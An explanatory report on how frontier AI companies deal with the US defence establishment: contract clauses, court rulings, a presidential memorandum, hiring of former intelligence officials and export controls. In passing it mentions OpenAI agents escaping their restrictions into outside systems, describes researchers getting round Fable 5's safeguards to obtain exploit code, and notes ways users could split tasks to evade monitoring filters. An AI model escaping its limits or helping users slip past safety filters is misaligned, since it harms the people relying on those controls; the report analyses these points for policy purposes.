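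A company that adapted a model by training it on classified data could not bring the new weights back to its ordinary offices, and uncleared researchers could not examine them. Whenever the company released a better base model, cleared staff would have to repeat the classified training. Such training is therefore most attractive where the material differs greatly from anything public, such as the readings of a secret sensor.

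There is little public evidence that frontier companies have used classified material to build these models. The California court's account of Claude Gov doesn't mention it, and OpenAI's published terms don't address it. Anthropic has said that cleared employees built its models for classified use, but they could have worked with unclassified or invented examples.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company ruled out three uses, which it called "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

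The contract language is narrower than the red lines. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The rule on other high-stakes decisions also covers only those that already need a human's approval.

The department writes much of the policy in question. Its directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date.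 A court might read that as the policy in force when the department uses the system.

OpenAI also argues that a cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on an edge device. That is true of a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. The argument is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable connection, or for a system in a data center that chooses targets and sends the list to other machines. The company's safety filters might catch such uses, but cloud hosting alone would not prevent them.

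#### The surveillance clause

The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information and required the department to follow a list of surveillance laws. But it still allowed monitoring under some constraint, and officials might not count data bought from brokers as private. Anthropic had raised a similar worry in its talks with the department, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

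The March 2 amendment goes much further. It says OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It also records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, including with commercially acquired personal data. On its face, the ban would protect even a single American, because it is not limited to mass surveillance.

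The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow incidental collection, in which an agency targeting a foreigner also picks up messages from Americans. The new clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and the two sides might disagree over whether that phrase limits the ban.

OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This assurance is not in the two new clauses OpenAI quoted, and it would not cover the CIA, which is outside the department.

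#### The promises outside the quoted clauses

The harshest criticism came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and had just lost the department as a customer. In a leaked internal memo, he called the reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He apologized for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said the memo did not reflect his considered views.

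OpenAI responds to such criticism by saying that the contract is only one of several protections. The company says it also controls the safety stack, keeps the model in the cloud and involves staff with security clearances. It says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

This is a better answer than the contract language alone, but none of the clauses OpenAI quoted mentions the safety stack or the cleared staff. The full contract may well contain those commitments, but outsiders can't tell whether they bind the department or only describe how OpenAI intends to work. They also can't tell what happens if an OpenAI filter blocks something the department considers lawful, since the contract permits all lawful uses and OpenAI claims full discretion over the filters.

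### What could cleared researchers check?

OpenAI says cleared engineers will help the government use its models, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". It is probably using "in the loop" more loosely than the military, for which the phrase means that a human approves an action before it happens. OpenAI says the researchers will help improve the systems over time, and a small team couldn't approve every request from a large department.

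With access to prompts and responses, the researchers could test whether the model still refuses what it should, whether the classifiers work on real military language and whether users have found ways around them. This would be an improvement over Claude Gov, for which Anthropic could do none of these tests.

Cleared staff would find it much harder to check whether a use was lawful than whether a filter worked. Suppose that Tarn AI, the fictional company from the first section, has a similar agreement and that its cleared researcher, Maria, reviews flagged requests. A user has asked the model to match 5,000 phone numbers against location records bought from a data broker. Maria can see that the filter worked, but she can't tell from the prompt whether the numbers belong to Americans, where the list came from or whether a court approved the search. That information may be in another system,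 in a compartment she can't access. She would need it to determine whether the request breached a clause like OpenAI's.

She would also see only what the logs contain. A user could split the task into harmless-looking steps, or have the model write a program and then run it elsewhere.

Maria could tell her uncleared colleague Jonas that the classifier misses a certain type of request, but if it were classified which unit made the requests or why, she couldn't tell him that. She could take a suspected breach to a cleared executive or a government inspector general. But Tarn's two excluded directors would have to decide whether to keep the contract, without knowing what she found. If Tarn said publicly that its researchers had found no violations, people outside the company would find that hard to test.

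All of this depends on a network that the customer controls. The government approves the accounts, decides who has a need to know and can remove a researcher's access. Filter updates must go through a controlled transfer into the classified environment, and officials could delay or refuse them. OpenAI can end the contract over a breach only if it detects one. If another contractor or the government operates the servers, OpenAI might need that operator's cooperation to switch the model off.

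### Anthropic's two refusals

In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, exchanged drafts from December to early March.

Anthropic gave different reasons for each refusal. It did not consider current models reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. That objection could weaken as the models improve. It objected to mass domestic surveillance partly on principle, because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights, whether or not it was legal. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

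The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer mid-operation could reasonably see it as a veto. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

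Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its models without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

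Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The department issued formal determinations on March 3. But the next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

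Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition. It told the court that the measures, if they stayed in place, could cut its revenue from defense-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the department had acted under two procurement laws. The San Francisco case challenged the department's action under a 2010 defense procurement law, along with the orders of the president and Hegseth. The Washington case challenged its action under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

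In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic on March 26 and ruled them unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She read the 2010 law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, and held that it did not apply to a company that openly insisted on a contract term. The department had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

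Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

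In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion, weighing one company's financial risk against the department's need for AI during an active military conflict. On September 25 it ruled for the department by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to Krumins and Ligon, the majority considered it the Secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology.

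The disagreement matters for every supplier of these models. The government first claimed that Anthropic could shut down or alter Claude during an operation. It dropped that claim in the San Francisco case and argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged new version. Testing can't fully rule out sabotage, because a hidden behavior might appear only in rare circumstances. Judge Rao made a similar point at the May hearing, calling the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

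But the same is true of any company's model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than others. Its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company. The evidence for that distrust was mostly that Anthropic had refused a term, asked about an operation and argued in public, which is weak evidence that it would secretly sabotage a military system. The D.C. Circuit majority, unlike Lin, was willing to leave that judgment to the Secretary.

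CCIA, a technology industry association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

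On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. For now, the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in department work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies, although Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

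### The NSA's reported use of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos, a new model, available for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Later that month, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said the NSA had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which had formally declared Anthropic's products a risk to its systems.

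Lin had suspended one of the two designations by then, but the exclusion at issue in Washington was still in force. The NSA may not have needed a new purchase to use Mythos, because the department had given its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and Anthropic provided some of its Mythos work to national security customers for free. The agency might also have been testing the model rather than relying on it.

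The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on Mythos with a company it considered an intolerable risk. She took this as a sign that its stated fear of sabotage was not genuine. A more charitable reading is that the NSA judged the model's cybersecurity abilities worth the risk, at least under its own controls.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump turned the department's position into general policy on June 5, 2026, while both cases were pending. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security roles. It replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject.

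Most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI into use faster. Agencies must buy from several suppliers and close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Government-only models can fall behind public ones because each new version needs separate testing and approval. The memorandum also calls for high-security computing facilities, a test range, common testing methods and a reserve of outside AI experts. Agencies are to set up shared exchanges of data and models, which could make training on government data easier.

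The provision that matters most to suppliers requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording is unclear about whether approval would permit only modification or the other actions too. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) follows the broader reading and describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval.

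Claude Gov already met much of this standard, because Anthropic could not reach its models after delivery. OpenAI's deployment seems harder to reconcile with it, because a company that runs and updates its own classifiers can block requests and change how the system behaves. OpenAI could ask for approval of each update, or the department could accept the filters as part of the system it agreed to buy. But if officials treated a blocked request as preventing use, OpenAI would have to give up the control it presents as its main safeguard. NSPM-11 doesn't mention safety filters, so whether OpenAI's deployment complies depends on how officials apply it.

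NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. A single refusal during negotiations would not obviously meet that test. Agencies may end a contract for default, meaning the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors, so working through a partner, as Anthropic did with Palantir, would not exempt a company.

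Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year for purposes such as testing, urgent operations and sharing threat intelligence. They must report each exception to the White House within 30 days. An arrangement like the NSA's reported use of Mythos could probably qualify.

The memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties and forbids using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses such assurances as lip service. The assurances also don't address Anthropic's objection that some mass surveillance might be lawful.

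The Secretary of War had 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version of that directive. A classified annex to the memorandum was due by the same deadline, so suppliers may have to follow rules that only their cleared staff can read.

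## What do former intelligence officials do at AI companies?

Former intelligence officials hold at least four kinds of job at AI companies. Some vote on a company's strategy as directors, some advise it, some run its security and some investigate its staff. These jobs carry very different powers:

| Role | Example | What the person can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting director | Paul Nakasone, OpenAI | Vote on strategy and on who runs the company | Has one vote among several and does not direct staff |
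| Adviser | David Cohen, Anthropic | Recommend, explain how agencies work, make introductions | The company can ignore the advice |
| Security executive | Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI | Set security rules and direct the people who enforce them | Answers to the company's management |
| Staff investigator | Anthropic's "internal risk" recruits | Look into employees' conduct and interview them | Others usually decide what happens to the employee |

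Much of this work needs no clearance. Former intelligence officials do not have permanent access to classified information, and even a former agency head has to meet the usual conditions before seeing any at a new employer.

### Directors

Paul Nakasone, an Army general, ran the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations on computer networks, until he retired in February 2024. He joined OpenAI's board that June. OpenAI (2024) linked the appointment to protecting its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data. The company also hoped he would help it learn how AI could defend frequent targets of hacking, such as hospitals and schools, but its announcement did not mention classified work.

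Nakasone started on the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which then made recommendations to the full board. By September 2026 the committee had the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. If he is still a member, his vote matters much more than it did when he joined. Individual members' votes are not public, so outsiders can't tell how he has affected any particular release.

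Paul Nakasone has other jobs besides his seat on OpenAI's board. Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists him as founding director of its Institute of National Defense, a research professor and an adviser to the chancellor. A part-time director can question a security plan and vote against it, but someone else has to carry it out.

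Nakasone was still on OpenAI's board in November 2026, but its membership had changed. In July OpenAI added two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interpreted their appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, joined the nonprofit board and the Safety and Security Committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

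Nakasone's appointment followed several incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and got into outside computer systems. His career prepared him well to judge whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the company's models, but less clearly to deal with models that break into systems themselves.

Amazon, whose servers host Claude for classified users, appointed a former NSA director before OpenAI did. Keith Alexander, who led the agency when Edward Snowden leaked its documents in 2013, joined Amazon's board in 2020.

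### Advisers

Anthropic announced its 11-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on August 27, 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*). Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, the NSA's former cybersecurity director, came from intelligence agencies. The council also included former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan (CDO Magazine, 2025). Other members had worked at the Department of Justice and the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

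The council's job is to help Anthropic find and develop uses of AI for the United States and its close allies, in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. It is also meant to deepen the company's partnerships with government and, as ExecutiveBiz reported, to support industry standards for national security uses. The council is mostly meant to help Anthropic work with government customers, not to protect the company from spies, though Luber and Cohen could presumably give useful advice on that too.

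A company may or may not pay its advisers. Being paid gives an adviser no extra formal power, but one who owned shares would gain personally when the company won contracts.

When Anthropic formed its council, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not announced anything similar, according to New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government*. OpenAI later hired a single adviser, naming former Secretary of the Army Dan Driscoll to the new position of Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization on November 2, 2026. He advises senior leaders, works with allied governments and explains to OpenAI's teams what national security institutions need. Driscoll comes from the military side of government rather than the intelligence agencies, and the announcement does not describe him as a director.

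Anthropic also appointed Richard Fontaine, a national security expert who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, to its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2025. The trust selects members of the company's board, so a trustee who dislikes the company's direction can help change who governs it. This gives trustees more power than members of Anthropic's advisory council, who can only argue for a change.

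### Security chiefs and investigators

OpenAI hired Mahairas as global head of corporate security in August 2025, after nearly 24 years at the FBI. He is in charge of security across the company, whether or not the work is classified. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarized. The summary doesn't include the CIA recruits' names, numbers or job titles, so it is unclear what they do at OpenAI.

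According to the same report, Anthropic's recruits from the intelligence agencies work in "internal risk" roles, where they monitor the company's own staff. Anthropic has told investors that people have sought jobs at the company under false identities, and that hostile states or competitors could pressure employees after they join.

The teams are growing quickly. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reported figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs on hiring for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spies:

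| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The figures group people by the work they do, so they include an unknown number who never worked for an intelligence agency. They also don't show how many hold clearances.

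OpenAI's advertisement for a senior global security investigator shows what the work can involve. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business report, describes months-long investigations that use system logs, access records and interviews. The investigator also reviews suppliers and works with the legal and personnel departments, and sometimes the police. Applicants need at least eight years' experience and a US government clearance. In early 2024, OpenAI asked for only three years' experience for a more junior investigator role.

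Stolen model weights are usually a trade secret rather than classified information, so the clearance requirement is likely meant in part to help investigators cooperate with the government. An investigator with a clearance and a need to know could receive a classified warning about a colleague, but could not tell the colleague's uncleared manager what was in it. The manager might then have to decide whether to restrict the colleague's access with very little evidence.

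An investigator has less formal authority than a director but may affect an individual researcher much more. Huxiu reported that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation. It also reported that security teams cannot veto company decisions, which makes them much weaker when a senior executive is taking the risk.

### What can a cleared director see?

A director with a clearance and a need to know can read a classified account of how a customer uses the company's model and question cleared employees about a failure or a suspected breach of contract. Federal rules allow a board to formally exclude its uncleared directors from classified matters, and if it does, only the cleared directors can oversee this work.

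Suppose Tarn AI, the fictional company from earlier sections, has seven directors: five with clearances and the two it excluded. A military customer complains that Tarn's model gave dangerous advice, and the details are Secret. The cleared directors who need the information for their oversight can read the complaint and question Maria, Tarn's cleared researcher. The excluded two might learn only that a customer has complained and that the repair will cost $3 million, yet they must vote on the budget without knowing what went wrong.

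The result depends largely on which directors are excluded. If one of them is the board's only AI researcher, the director best able to understand the failure can't examine it. A cleared director who spent 30 years in the customer's organization may know what to ask but may find it hard to treat that organization as an outsider would. Tarn could reduce both problems by finding a cleared director with technical knowledge and no past connection to the customer.

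Cleared directors also can't settle a disagreement by showing classified evidence to the rest of the board. If they recommended ending a contract for a classified reason, the other directors would have to accept or reject the recommendation without seeing the evidence.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, warns investors that certain contracts require clearances for its facilities and staff, and that it could lose work if it fails to get or keep them. Palantir warns, in a passage reproduced in TipRanks' *Risk Factors*, that classified programs may limit what investors can learn about the business. Neither warning identifies which directors can see the classified work.

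Some defense contractors disclose how they oversee classified work. Leonardo DRS, the listed American subsidiary of an Italian defense group, has described to shareholders the board committee that oversees classified matters and the company's security agreement with the government. It is unclear whether any frontier AI company has disclosed a similar arrangement. A company could probably disclose one without revealing anything about its classified contracts.

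### From AI companies into government

People also move from technology companies into government roles, sometimes without leaving their company. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a new Reserve unit, to advise the Army part-time on adopting technology. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

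Unlike a retired general on a company's board, these executives served as Army officers while still working for their companies. The Army got advice from people who knew what the newest systems could do, and companies that sell to the government, or might want to, got a close view of what the Army needed. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars officers on duty from taking part in government decisions that affect their own financial interests, but it is harder for any rule to stop them from remembering which problems the Army most wanted to solve when they return to their companies.

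An Army officer's commission does not give the officer's civilian employer a security clearance. Even if Weil saw classified plans as an Army officer, he could not discuss them with cleared OpenAI colleagues who had no need to know.

Driscoll was Secretary of the Army when it created Detachment 201. About 17 months later he joined OpenAI, whose product chief had been one of the unit's first members. These events show how closely connected the leaders of the Army and OpenAI have become, though they don't show that the two sides made a bargain.

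The government now plans a larger arrangement, a reserve of outside AI experts, which President Trump called for in a June 2026 memorandum. The White House says the reserve is part of an effort to strengthen the supply of talent, but its summary leaves open whether members could keep their jobs at AI companies or would need clearances. A reserve of cleared company employees would have more access and many more conflicts of interest than a panel of academics.

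### Influence or expertise?

Snowden, the former NSA contractor, called Nakasone's appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". He said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board and told people never to trust OpenAI or its products (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision*). His suspicion has a serious basis, since the documents he leaked showed that the NSA had obtained large amounts of data from American technology companies. But his post did not identify anything Nakasone had done at OpenAI.

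A director who spent decades in intelligence may find an agency's request more reasonable than other directors do, which would give the government real influence without any secret orders. Outsiders would find that influence very difficult to prove.

The public record only partly fits Snowden's claim. A critic could reasonably point out that in February 2026, with Nakasone on the board, OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract for "all lawful purposes" within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. However, OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, five months before he joined, so its move toward military work had already begun. OpenAI also gave an assurance that the NSA would not use the service without a new agreement. That would be odd if OpenAI had appointed Nakasone to bring in his old agency, although a later agreement could still give the NSA access.

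Anthropic is harder for the critics to explain. Despite its council of former officials, the company kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Government lawyers then called the company an "unacceptable risk to national security" in a court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. If the council was a channel for government control, it failed on the two terms the Pentagon wanted most. Anthropic did give up most of its other restrictions on military use in the months after the council began work, but the Pentagon was demanding this directly, so the council need not have been responsible.

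Another explanation is that the companies are trying to influence the government. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) argues that AI companies recruit former agency leaders to win public contracts and reassure the administration. Tom's Hardware saw Anthropic's council as a way for the company to secure its place in the national security market. The council's mandate and Driscoll's job description support this explanation, since both involve work with government institutions.

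It is unclear whether well-connected advisers help AI companies win government contracts. Anthropic won its Pentagon agreement the month before it announced its advisory council, and the council did not prevent the company's break with the Pentagon seven months later. In May 2026 the Department of War reached agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. With demand that broad, it is hard to credit any one company's contract to its advisers.

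The argument that AI companies hire former intelligence officials for their expertise is strongest for security staff. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. Prosecutors alleged that he had been communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family. Hiring experienced investigators is an obvious response to such a threat, and hiring dozens of them would be expensive if the aim were only to please the government. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that companies want more such people than they can find.

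It is less clear how well these former officials perform. The alleged bugging came more than two years after Nakasone joined OpenAI's board and over a year after Mahairas took over its corporate security. Someone found the device, which may count as a success, but other attempts may have gone unnoticed. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can reach sensitive information. Companies can adopt such controls without hiring former intelligence officials, though those officials might design them well.

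Former intelligence officials may be useful on an AI company's board as well as in its security department. If an executive is in a relationship with someone suspected of passing information to a foreign government, the executive may no longer be willing to listen by the time security staff raise concerns. A security chief who reports to that executive can do little more than repeat the warning, but directors can investigate and, if necessary, remove the executive.

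## Who is kept from working on frontier systems?

A researcher can lose access to a frontier AI system under three sets of rules. Non-citizens can't fill jobs that require a security clearance. Export controls can prevent a company from sharing certain technology with foreign persons, who include staff on temporary visas but not green card holders or refugees. Companies also vet their own staff, and anyone, including a citizen, can lose access as a result.

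The difference became important in June 2026, when the government used export controls to cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from the company's newest models. The order had nothing to do with clearances or classified information.

### Foreign-born and non-citizen

The leading AI companies don't publish the nationalities of their staff, so people usually cite figures on where prominent researchers were born or went to university.

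CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, identified 217 leading AI researchers in the United States from their publications and citations between 2010 and 2021. Seventy percent were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China and 14 from India. But about three-quarters held university posts when they published this work, and most were late in their careers or retired. The 70 percent figure may therefore describe the professors who trained today's frontier researchers better than it describes those researchers.

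MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) grouped researchers who published at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, by the country where they earned their undergraduate degrees. Among those working at US institutions in 2022, 38 percent had earned those degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. About 63 percent therefore had a first degree from abroad.

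Where someone took their first degree is a rough guide to where they are from. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China, but MacroPolo's method would count him as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley.

The evidence on frontier companies is mostly anecdotal. When Meta launched its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). These were star hires and may not be typical of the staff.

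None of these figures measures citizenship. A researcher who was born in Beijing and became a US citizen in 2015 is foreign-born, but can hold a clearance and is not a foreign person under export law. The closest figure to a measure of citizenship covers only students. The National Foundation for American Policy found that 70 percent of graduate students in AI-related fields at US universities came from another country, as VOA (2023) reported. Most international students hold temporary visas, but many of those who stay later become permanent residents or citizens. The share of non-citizens at a frontier company is probably well below 70 percent, but outsiders can't say by how much.

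### One team of 100 researchers

Suppose that Tarn AI, the fictional company from earlier sections, has 100 researchers working on its next model. All the numbers here are invented:

- 35 US citizens born in the United States;
- 25 immigrants who have become US citizens;
- 18 green card holders, including Jonas;
- 2 refugees;
- 20 people on temporary work visas.

Sixty-five of them are foreign-born, 40 are non-citizens and only 20 are foreign persons.

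Tarn wins a classified contract that needs six researchers. Its 40 non-citizens are ineligible, apart from the rare exceptions described earlier. Most of its 60 citizens don't get clearances either, because the contract doesn't need them. The other 94 researchers keep working on the public model.

Under the deemed-export rule in US export controls, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. The rule can affect only the team's 20 visa holders, and it doesn't normally bar them from the model. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put some model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

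The usual problem is that a model might reveal controlled technical information to the person testing it, for example in a test of whether it can help someone build a chemical weapon. Suppose four of Tarn's visa holders run such tests. Two come from partner countries, and license exceptions cover the technology involved. The other two are Chinese citizens, who have no comparable exception, so Tarn moves them to other work while it applies for licenses.

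Tarn can vet all 100 researchers. It decides to keep three away from the raw weights: a visa holder who hid a business interest abroad, a naturalized citizen who refused to fill in the questionnaire, and a US-born citizen with large unexplained debts.

| Barrier | Who can lose access | How many at Tarn | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship rule for clearances | Non-citizens | 40 | Classified work |
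| Deemed-export rule in ordinary use | Foreign persons whose work involves controlled technology | 2 | Certain tests, unless licensed |
| Export order covering a whole model | All foreign persons | 20 | The model itself |
| Employer's vetting | Anyone | 3 | The most sensitive access |

The citizenship rule excludes the most people but leaves nearly all frontier research open to them. An export order covering a whole model would affect half as many people but might prevent them from doing their jobs at all.

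### The directive of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12.

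The letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting either model anywhere or releasing it to a foreign person, even inside the United States. The license had to be individually validated, and Anthropic could face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, Reuters reported in the Miami Herald.

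The restriction took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign national employees, who lost access too. Nearly a week later, many workers still had little idea why the government had acted, according to a New York Times report summarized in NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*.

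Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order did not cover green card holders, although some coverage described it as applying to everyone at Anthropic who was not a US citizen.

#### Was the danger real?

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was and how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had told Amodei to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

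Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond those other public models already posed, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order, which they argued could help America's adversaries.

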